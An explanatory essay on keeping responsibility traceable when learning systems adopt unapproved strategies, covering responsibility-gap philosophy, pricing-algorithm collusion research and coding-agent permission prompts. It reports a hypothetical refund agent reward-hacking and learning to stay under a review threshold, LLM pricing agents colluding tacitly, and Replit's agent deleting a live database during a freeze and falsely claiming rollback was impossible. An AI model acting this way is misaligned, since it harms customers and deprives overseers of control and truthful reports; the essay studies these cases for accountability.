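# Keeping responsibility traceable when autonomous systems learn unapproved strategies

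## How responsibility is lost when a system finds its own methods

An autonomous system is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Companies and public bodies use such systems to set prices, settle complaints, trade shares and write code. Many of these systems learn, which means that people specify a goal and a training process finds the methods. Much of their value comes from training's ability to find methods that no employee would have thought of. But when one of those methods does harm, it can be hard to say who is responsible, because there may be nobody who chose the method or can explain it.

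### An invented refund agent

Suppose an online retailer receives 10,000 complaints a day and hands them to an agent, an autonomous system built on a language model that uses tools, in this case the order database, email and the payment system. A software supplier (the developer) built and trains the agent, and the retailer (the deployer) uses it. The head of customer service wants complaints closed quickly. Company policy requires customers to send a photograph of the fault to get a refund, unless the carrier damaged the parcel in transit.

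The supplier trains the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earned a higher reward. The reward is high when a complaint closes within minutes and stays closed. At first the agent's responses vary. Sometimes it asks for a photograph, which takes two days. Sometimes it refuses, and the customer writes again. Occasionally it pays at once and files the claim as "damaged in transit", which needs no photograph, and the complaint closes in a minute. Every week the supplier retrains the agent on the latest complaints, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the better-rewarded responses more likely. After a couple of months the agent is paying 100 claims a day that policy excludes, all filed as transit damage. At $40 each, that costs $4,000 a day.

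This pattern is a learned strategy because no person wrote it. It is also unapproved because no person with authority examined and accepted it, and that would be true even if no policy forbade it. Engineers call this kind of result reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Here, the reward measured speed but not compliance with the refund policy. The strategy is also opaque, meaning people cannot reliably read it from the system's code, parameters or output. The code describes how to train the agent, the parameters are numbers with no entry for refunds, and each payment looks like an ordinary transit-damage case. The pattern shows up only when somebody compares the refunds with the carrier's damage reports.

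Everyday speech often confuses several terms that matter here. A person bears moral responsibility for an outcome when others may fairly praise or blame them for it, which normally requires some knowledge and control. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability and focus on who must pay rather than who must answer for what happened. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did, why, under whose authority and who knew. The retailer might owe the carrier money for false damage claims even though no employee did anything blameworthy. The head of customer service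 might have to account to the board for refunds nobody had mentioned to her. Both could happen even if the records were too poor for anyone to learn why the money was paid out.

An investigator who arrives after the strategy has run for 90 days, with $360,000 gone, has these questions to answer:

- **Who set the goal?** The head of customer service asked for speed, and the supplier's engineers turned speed into a reward. The refund policy dropped out somewhere between them.
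- **Who approved the system?** An operations manager signed it off after a two-week trial. The version in the trial did not yet have the strategy, so the signature covers the system and says nothing about the method.
- **What did it learn?** To find out, the investigator needs saved versions of the agent, so as to run old complaints through each one and see when the behaviour began.
- **Who could have stopped it?** A support clerk had a pause button. The clerk saw single refunds and never the totals.
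- **Who knew, and when?** A finance analyst noticed the rise in transit damage in the sixth week and emailed a colleague, who did nothing.

Without an audit trail, a time-ordered record of actions, approvals and versions, most of these answers would rest on memory.

### What approval costs

Approval is a recorded decision by a person with authority to allow an action, a range of actions, a system or a method. The retailer could try to fix the problem by requiring approval for every complaint the agent settles, but the reviews would cost nearly four times as much as the bad refunds. If a careful review takes three minutes, 10,000 reviews a day take 500 hours, which requires 72 reviewers working seven hours each. At $30 an hour, that comes to $15,000 a day. Customers would also wait longer, since a complaint that the agent could have closed in a minute at midnight would be held until the morning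 shift.

Checking a random 5% of decisions is far cheaper, at 500 reviews, 25 hours and $750 a day. It leaves 9,500 decisions a day unreviewed, including on average 95 of the 100 bad ones, so it stops few bad refunds. It is better at revealing that a strategy exists. If *k* of the day's actions follow the strategy and reviewers check a random share *s* of all the day's actions, the chance that they see at least one of the *k* is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With *s* = 0.05, that chance is 99.4% for *k* = 100 and 23% for a rarer strategy with *k* = 5.

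Those figures hold only if reviewers recognise every bad refund they see, and a transit-damage refund looks fine on its own. If reviewers catch only one in five, the effective *s* falls to 0.01, and the daily chance of detection drops to 63% for the common strategy and 5% for the rare one. The retailer can tolerate a few days' delay at $4,000 a day. Delay is harder to tolerate for what engineers and lawyers might call a consequential action, one that is costly or hard to undo or that affects people outside the organisation, because the first unreviewed instance may do the damage.

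A learning system can learn to avoid a rule that triggers human review, because the rule is part of the environment it learns from. If a person must review every refund above $200, waiting for that review lowers the system's reward, so training will tend to favour offers of $199.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and no one had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible for it. The standard argument that such gaps exist comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and has five steps.

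1. **Responsibility requires knowledge and control.** A person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this well. If someone burns down the house with a working candle, that person is responsible; if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
2. **The maker of a learning system loses control of it.** A programmer who writes every line can explain every line. A neural network, the kind of model inside the refund agent, stores what it has learned as numerical weights spread across the whole network. There is no list to inspect, so its maker can only feed it test cases and watch.
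3. **Useful systems go on learning in use.** The lifts in a 90-floor tower should wait at floor 34 while a conference is on there, and stop doing so when it ends. They learn this by trial and error, so errors are part of how they work. Even a proof that waiting times will eventually reach an optimum does not stop a lift from stranding an executive for half an hour on the way there.
4. **Close supervision is impossible or uneconomic.** The machine may have information the operator lacks, or may act too fast, or a supervisor may cost too much.
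5. **Society will not give these machines up**, because simpler and checkable programs cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions, and that blaming somebody for them anyway would be unjust. One of his examples closely resembles the refund agent. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can vary its own gait. It finds that galloping saves battery power and begins to gallop, though nobody chose that gait for it, and one day it gallops into a small child.

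The second step of Matthias's argument has held up well. The third is true of some systems but not others, because a developer who freezes the parameters before release can at least test exactly what users will get, even if the range of situations they will use it in remains open. The fourth step is the weak one. Matthias discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, and remarks that if an expert could check every such machine, nobody would need the machine. That is a point about cost and scarcity. The retailer could hire 72 reviewers, but somebody decided not to, knowing roughly what would go unreviewed. Matthias concedes that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* learning lifts without a proper warning of the dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter, while several of his critics consider it the central issue.

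### Four gaps, or none

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that blame is only one of the forms of responsibility that can be lost.

The *culpability gap* is another name for the problem Matthias described. Someone causes an avoidable harm, such as a crash involving an automated driving system, but has a legitimate excuse because no individual could have predicted or prevented it. Besides leaving the harm unpunished, this gives people who can count on an excuse less reason to be careful and makes victims less likely to receive compensation.

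The *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their decisions to one another, whether or not blame is involved. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient. In the invented case, the clerk cannot tell a customer why she had to send a photograph when her neighbour was paid without one.

Public bodies must also explain themselves to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. A *public accountability gap* opens when they cannot do so. The cause is often organisational, as discretion moves from case officers to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private contractors whom voters cannot question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors for US welfare systems who could not or would not say why their software had failed.

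The last is the forward-looking *active responsibility gap*, which exists when people who design or use a system do not see that preventing harm is part of their job, or see it but lack the skill or motivation to act. The engineers who wrote a reward for speed and never asked about refund policy fit this description, and the agent's opacity does not excuse them. This seems the most useful of the four distinctions for an organisation, because it identifies a failure at a point when people could still have acted to prevent harm.

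Others deny that there is a gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, holds that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, presents Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. Either responsibility for what the machine did traces back to a human, so there is no gap, or it traces back to nobody and the machine is not a fit target for blame either. In the second case, it was a mistake to demand someone to blame. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility might be appropriate for some machines.

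The first half of the dilemma is fair, and it means that anyone who claims a gap has to show that the tracing fails. In the second half, Tigard concedes most of Matthias's position, accepting that nobody answers for the harm and denying only that this is a defect. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that robust intuitions call for. On that definition, Tigard closes the gap by giving up the intuition that someone should answer for the harm, which will not satisfy the carrier facing 9,000 false damage claims.

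Vallor and Vierkant (2024) object instead to the first premise. In *Find the Gap*, they draw on cognitive science to argue that people have limited insight into their own conduct and limited control over it, but that we hold one another responsible anyway. If they are right, opacity and weak control alone do not distinguish autonomous systems from people, though such systems can make both problems worse.

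### Answering for what one delegates

The most practical reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for harm because of their earlier choices, even when they lacked knowledge and control at the moment it happened. A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little control over the car, but we still blame the driver because they chose to drink and then drive. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) extends this idea to delegation. A washing machine does what its maker and user specified, whereas an autonomous system takes over work that would require a human to make decisions, under instructions that leave the details open. People who hand over decisions in this way give up control on purpose, so their lack of control cannot excuse them.

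According to Porter, the handover happens at three levels: a user puts the system to work, a regulator approves systems of that kind, and developers set the limits within which it acts. A harm is *attributable* to all of them, meaning that each is open to moral appraisal for it, whether or not anyone foresaw it. They are also *blameworthy* if they were negligent or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

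The analogy is imperfect because everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving, whereas the operations manager who approved the refund agent had no particular reason to expect false damage reports. But Porter's account does not require that foresight. The test is whether switching on a system that pays out money and retrains itself weekly, after a two-week trial and with no check on totals, was a defensible decision given what people knew then. An investigator can judge that if there is a record of who decided and what information they had. The delegation view is therefore the best working answer to Matthias for any organisation that keeps such records, though it does not settle how to divide the blame among several people who each delegated a little.

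### Many hands and the nearest human

That difficulty is older than machine learning. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) revisits them for machine learning. The first is "many hands", which means that when many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to attribute moral responsibility to any of them. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership without liability, where firms own the technology but escape responsibility for what it does.

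The refund case shows the problem of many hands. An executive named a target, engineers wrote a reward, a manager signed a form, and an analyst sent an email. Each did something fairly ordinary, and each can point to the others. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that supposed AI responsibility gaps are always cases of either this problem or the responsibility of groups acting as one agent. If the problem is many hands, an organisation can reduce it by deciding beforehand who answers for the reward, the approval and the monitoring. If Matthias is right, the people named will still lack control. The refund case suggests that both can be true of the same incident. Nobody could have predicted the transit-damage trick, but a named person with the duty to compare refunds with the carrier's reports would have found it within weeks.

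Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and the people behind it.

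Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes delivered nothing because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed that these valves were closed, and no gauge directly showed the water level in the steam generators. The operators, misled by the readings they did have, concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

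The operators made the accident worse, and Elish does not dispute it. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and designers had built a control room that hid the state of the plant. The headlines still blamed human error. The presidential commission criticised systemic failings but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish sees the same risk for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The driver's job was to monitor the car's systems and take over in an emergency, and the driver faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

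Three Mile Island involved no learning system, but the same pattern applies to systems that learn, and it complicates human approval as a remedy. If the retailer hired the 72 reviewers, each would approve about 140 decisions a day at three minutes per decision. They would see individual transit-damage refunds that looked plausible, but never the totals. Every bad refund would then have a reviewer's name on it, and the investigator could hold that reviewer accountable, even though the reviewer had no part in setting the reward and no way to see the strategy.

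## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Any single price that software sets looks ordinary, like any one of the refund agent's payments. The strategy is in how two rivals' systems respond to each other over weeks or months. If those responses keep prices high, customers pay more because of a strategy that no manager at either company chose.

The *competitive price* here is the one at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price, given what the other charges. Prices can exceed that level for many reasons. Economists call it *collusion* only when sellers follow a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes cuts, so that cutting prices is unprofitable. Collusion is *tacit* when it arises without agreement or communication.

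### Two sellers and a table of numbers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple algorithms would learn to keep prices high by themselves. They simulated a market with two sellers of similar products, each using an algorithm that set its price by Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which reuses this market, reports that with a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.93. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. In each period, both algorithms set their prices at the same moment, and then customers bought.

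An algorithm observes the prices that both sellers charged in the previous period and the profit it has just earned. It has no information about demand or about the rival's costs, and no way to send a message. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible next prices, so its memory is a table of 3,375 cells. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total profit, now and later, that follows from charging a given price in a given situation. After each period the algorithm updates one cell:

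Q_new(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) Q_old(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max Q_old(*s′*, *a′*)]

- *s* is the state, meaning the pair of prices from the previous period, and *a* is the price the algorithm has just charged.
- *π* is the profit that price earned.
- *s′* is the new state, and max Q_old(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest value in the table for any next price *a′* in that state.
- *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later profit.
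- *α*, also between 0 and 1, is the learning rate, the weight on new information.

Suppose a cell holds 5.0, the price earns 0.30, and the best value in the new state is 6.0. With *δ* = 0.95 and *α* = 0.15, the bracketed term is 0.30 + 5.70 = 6.00, and the cell rises to 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 6.0 = 5.15.

The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest Q-value, but it sometimes picks one at random to explore. The probability of a random pick in period *t* is e^(−*βt*). In the main experiment *β* was 4 × 10⁻⁶, so this probability was still about 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and ended each one when neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods.

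They measured the outcome by the *profit gain*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 when the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist who owned both.

### What happens after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues found a final profit gain between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning and exploration rates they tried. In the main experiment it was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, a slower decline than is usual in experiments with human players.

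High prices could mean that the algorithms had learned badly, so the researchers ran two kinds of check. They first removed the memory of past prices, which made retaliation impossible, or lowered *δ*, the weight on later profit, which made it pointless. Prices then fell close to the competitive level. With *δ* at 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%, and the coarse price list alone could account for most of that.

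The second check was to force a price cut and watch. A common case ran like this:

1. **Period 0.** Both sellers have settled on a price of 1.78.
2. **Period 1.** The researchers override one algorithm and make it charge less, for this period only. The other still charges 1.78.
3. **Period 2.** The rival, following its own table, cuts its price by about 13%, to 1.54. The seller that had been forced to cut is now back on its own table, and it prices just above the rival instead of returning to 1.78.
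4. **The next few periods.** Both prices climb. In most cases the price war is over within five to seven periods.

The forced price cut cost the seller that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the cut was small, both sellers charged even less than the reduced price in the following period, which would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to a resting point.

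The researchers programmed the update rule, the list of prices and the goal of earning profit, but not the punishment. The algorithm can learn to punish by trial and error because its table has separate entries for "we both charged 1.78" and "the other seller has just cut". It can learn a high price for the first and a low one for the second. If a company used such a system, a manager might approve the goal and the range of prices, but the punishment would be an unapproved strategy.

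The researchers could look up in the table what each algorithm would do in every possible situation, but they still struggled to describe the strategies, which varied so much between sessions that averaging them showed no recognisable pattern. They found the punishment by interfering with a working copy instead. An investigator with a saved version of a real company's system could do the same.

The experiment has limits, including a very simple market. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods, which would be years if a period lasted a few minutes, although profits began to rise much earlier. The algorithms also learned strategies specific to their partners. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time.

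### German petrol stations

Germany has unusually good data on petrol prices. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public body in real time so that drivers can compare prices. These reports also let rivals' software monitor the prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after learning-based pricing software became widely available in 2017.

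No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from pricing data. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

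Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't, for instance by having better managers. To account for this, the study used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a head office decision, which would make each station more likely to adopt but should have little to do with that station's own circumstances. By this estimate, adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by roughly 15%.

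Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then they rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. If the software had merely predicted demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too.

The timing also fits. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Stations there became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This pattern looks a lot like the simulated sellers' behavior.

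This is good evidence that the software softened competition, but weaker evidence of how it did so. The researchers had to guess which stations had adopted the software and never saw an algorithm, and they stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any station brand or software company. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. The economist Joseph Harrington notes that software from one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, and Harrington (2024) treats petrol as a natural market for outside developers. Two stations that buy from the same vendor may be sharing a tool, which is a different problem from two systems that learn separately.

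### Language models as pricing managers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that a language model, unlike Q-learning, doesn't need long training in one market, because its developer has already trained it on broad data and a shop can instruct it in plain words. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for the two sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it recent prices and its own short notes. Lee reports that prices quickly rose above the competitive level without the agents communicating, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose.

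Lee then asked what happens when rivals use models from different companies. The experiment had four sellers, 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination of models, and the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning turned down as far as it would go. In this larger market the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. When one model ran all four sellers, the results were:

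| Model | Average profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |

GPT-5 nano's figure is negative because its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt everyone. Gemini had a milder version of the same problem. It started at a price of 3.00 in every run, and in four of its 20 runs all the sellers stayed at that price.

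Mixing the models did not reliably help customers. The profit gain averaged 31% across all mixed markets and 40% when all four sellers used the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one seller per model was clearly more competitive, with a gain of 2%. In mixed markets Gemini tended to pull prices up, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. This complicates assigning liability, because the company whose system raised the price may not be the one that profited.

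The agents also left written notes. The word "collude" or "collusion" appeared in the notes for 34% of DeepSeek's decisions, 23% of Gemini's, 21% of Claude's and 0.1% of GPT's. Lee is rightly cautious about treating the notes as the models' real reasons. Still, a company that stored such notes without reading them would have a dated description of a strategy that nobody there had approved.

### Coordination or bad statistics?

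Some economists doubt that the simulated sellers are colluding. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues in which apparent collusion comes from too little exploration. On that view, the algorithms keep prices high because they haven't discovered that a lower price would be more profitable, not because they have learned to coordinate.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows how ordinary software could learn to keep prices high. Each seller in the model fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, ignores what rivals charge, and sets whatever price looks most profitable. In an invented example, two shops have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. The competitive price is 3.33 and the monopoly price is 5. If the shops happen to change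 their prices in step, so that *r* always equals *p*, each shop's records show sales of 10 − *p*, and customers appear half as sensitive to price as they are. The most profitable price for that estimated demand is 5, so both shops charge the monopoly price without punishing or even watching each other.

Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the competitive level when sellers start by trying similar prices that are all above or all below that level. The sellers do not need to coordinate these trials, because the pricing rule makes their prices move together afterwards. Simulations based on Boston's rental market gave similar results.

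*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, October 2026) narrows the conditions under which this happens. It studies sellers that also ignore their rivals but never stop experimenting with prices. Prices converge to the competitive level if these sellers experiment enough, but can settle at almost any level if they experiment too little. Sellers that take rivals' prices into account earn more, so companies have a reason to stop ignoring them. The two papers are largely consistent, because Baek and colleagues' sellers experiment only at the start, and Wu and Zeevi agree that high prices can persist in that case.

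The objection therefore holds against anyone who treats a high price as proof of collusion. It is weaker against Calvano and colleagues, who found that sellers retaliated when one was forced to cut its price, and that they priced almost competitively when retaliation was useless. Lee's results with language models fall somewhere in between. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about a fifth of the time, so the threat of retaliation can't fully explain the high prices.

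Which explanation is right matters for accountability. A company can find out who chose to leave rivals' prices out of a demand model, and why, but it has no equivalent person to ask about a punishment that emerged from trial and error. The choice to omit rivals' prices may not be innocent. Wu and Zeevi remark that opaque algorithms give sellers plausible deniability.

### Why competition law struggles

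Enforcers of competition law mostly look for contact between rivals. In the United States, tacit collusion alone does not violate the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites the reason Stephen Breyer gave as a judge in 1988. Courts tolerate such pricing because they can't sensibly order a company to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react, not because the pricing is good.

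British law has a similar gap. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, set out its position in *AI and collusion* (March 2026). The prohibition in the Competition Act applies only to an agreement or a *concerted practice*, which means knowing cooperation that falls short of an agreement. But the CMA can also open a market investigation, and may be able to remedy the effects of coordination without establishing that the companies reached any understanding. That could help customers, but it would not identify anyone at fault.

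The CMA distinguishes three situations. In the first, companies use software to carry out a deal they have already made, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. Their conduct was plainly illegal. In the second, rivals pass confidential information through a common tool, which can be illegal. In the third, systems learn to coordinate by themselves. The CMA describes this as possible and does not say that it would be unlawful.

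It advises companies to audit their data and algorithms where necessary and, if they use language models, to consider explicitly banning collusion in the instructions. Instructions alone may have little effect. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a different simulated market and found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

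The US Department of Justice remarked in May 2026 that software leaves digital evidence. This makes a cartel run through software easier to prove than one arranged in person. But when pricing algorithms learn independently to keep prices high, even complete logs of every price and response may not show the agreement that the law requires. Calvano and colleagues observe that their algorithms left no trace of concerted action, because there was none.

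The department's best-known case in this area concerns a shared tool, RealPage's software that recommends rents to landlords. In a 2024 lawsuit, the department alleged that landlords used it to pool confidential information and align their rents. A proposed settlement announced in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using competitors' non-public data when its software sets rents, and any such data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

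Those terms work because RealPage operates between the landlords. It collects the data and designs the features, so a court can order it to stop, and its contracts and data flows show who took part. If two landlords each trained their own system on public rents, no vendor would connect them and there would be no confidential data to cut off. The RealPage settlement would not restrict the strategy learned by the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study, because those sellers used only prices that both could see.

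Some lawmakers have gone further than the settlement. San Francisco banned algorithmic rent-setting in 2024, and California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that rules against every implicit exchange of information between algorithms are self-defeating. They prove that, in some games, a broad class of algorithms that learn well cannot avoid revealing useful information through their actions. This is a strong objection to requiring algorithms to be fully independent of one another, but it seems much weaker against a ban on pooling confidential leases.

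### Auditing prices without reading the code

Regulators could instead judge a system by what it did. Hartline and colleagues proposed in 2024 that sellers log their prices and sales so that an auditor can check statistically whether each seller was responding competitively to the market. The auditor doesn't need access to the code, which would explain little if the system is a neural network. The auditor can test each seller separately, so a company can comply whatever its rivals do.

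The measure is *regret*. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it as the average amount per round by which a learner fell short of the best single action in hindsight. For a seller with unit cost *c*, the profit from price *p* in a given round is (*p* − *c*) times the sales at that price, so:

regret = (profit from the best single price − profit actually earned) / number of rounds

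An example from the 2024 paper, scaled up to dollars, shows how this works. Customers value each of two sellers' products at anything between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. Seller A has a unit cost of $10, and Seller B charges $66. Out of every 1,000 customers:

| A's price | A's sales | Profit per sale | A's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $66 | 282 | $56 | $15,800 |
| $60 | 342 | $50 | $17,100 |
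| $52 | 422 | $42 | $17,700 |

If A charges $66, its regret is about $1.90 per customer. A competitive seller would notice this and cut its price, so persistent regret is a warning sign that a seller is holding to a collusive price.

However, simple regret is too easy to game. Suppose A can recognise customers who value both products at $50 or less, and offers them a price of $30. That adds 100 sales and $2,000, for a total of about $17,800, which is higher than the total for any single price in the table. A now has no regret by the simple measure, even though it still charges everyone else $66.

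Hartline and colleagues therefore use *calibrated regret*, the largest average gain a seller could have made by following a fixed rule for replacing the prices it charged. For example, the rule might replace every $66 price with $52. Seller A would have earned $1,900 more by making that change and keeping its $30 offers, so the audit catches A.

An auditor can't observe what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. In the original proposal, the algorithm must therefore give every price some chance of being used and record those chances. If it charges $52 only 5% of the time, the auditor counts each sale at that price 20 times to estimate what the seller would have earned by always charging $52. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement by letting a seller avoid some prices altogether, but the auditor then makes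 the assumptions about those prices that are least favorable to the seller.

An advantage of the audit is that it does not require settling the dispute about coordination and bad statistics. In the two-shop example, each shop earns 25 by charging 5 but would earn about 28 by charging 3.75 while the other stayed at 5, so both have regret even though they never coordinated. Sellers that avoid cutting prices for fear of retaliation also have regret, because the measure takes the rival's price in each round as given. As a legal rule, the audit would therefore be stricter on algorithms than current law is on people, who are allowed to avoid price cuts for that reason. Hartline and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that good algorithms with low regret already exist, so any seller could use one.

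The audit can miss sellers that keep prices high, because the auditor knows only a range for the seller's costs and gives the seller the benefit of the doubt within it. In the simple case where A charges everyone $66, that price would be right for a seller with a cost of about $38, so A passes if the auditor thinks costs of up to $40 are plausible. In a 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues tested Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The sellers failed when the auditor knew their costs precisely, but looked competitive when the auditor's range extended far enough above their true costs. The researchers suggest a separate inquiry into what costs are reasonable in the industry. A seller could also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

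A failed audit does not prove collusion, since the seller may be bad at setting prices. The result covers only one period of trading and does not certify the algorithm for later periods. Investigators also can't determine from price logs who chose the goal, who accepted the system or who noticed the rising margins. Neither the audit nor the CMA's advice requires a company to name the person who approved its pricing algorithm, although rules for trading firms do require this.

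## Coding agents that ask permission before each action

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer, originally asked a person to approve each risky action before it happened, unlike pricing algorithms, which set prices without a manager approving each one. Even with these approvals, responsibility can be hard to trace, because users tire of the requests and turn many of them off, and a person who approves a command may not have read it.

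### How a permission prompt works

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Suppose a developer tells it to fix a failing test in a shop's payment software. The language model reads some files, then proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a program. The software around the model checks whether the action needs permission before carrying it out. Under the original default, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, every file write and every shell command needed approval. A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to do something, from listing files to erasing a disk. Reading and searching files needed no approval, since neither changes anything.

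The developer sees the text of the proposed command and can allow or refuse it. The session transcript records the developer's messages, the agent's commands and their results, so an investigator could later work out what ran. Clicking "allow" does not record what the developer thought the command would do.

Developers can also stop the prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing a standing rule into a settings file, or starting a session in a mode that skips every prompt. A narrow rule might cover one program that formats code, but a rule for Python covers any Python program, including one the agent just wrote to delete a folder, so it permits nearly everything. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command outright and another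 43% whose rules covered a whole language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off.

Each of these settings is an approval, but of actions that nobody has seen yet.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was nine days into building a web app with the coding agent from Replit, a platform for creating software by describing it. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything without his approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he was able to recover the data.

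Lemkin had authorised the agent to build the app, then withdrew its authority to change anything when he imposed the freeze. But the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. The agent could still write to the live data because Replit apps had until then used one database for both development and real customers, according to a company announcement reproduced by PulseAugur, a news aggregator. The false statement about the rollback may have resulted from the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which SaaStr, the website of Lemkin's business community, notes.

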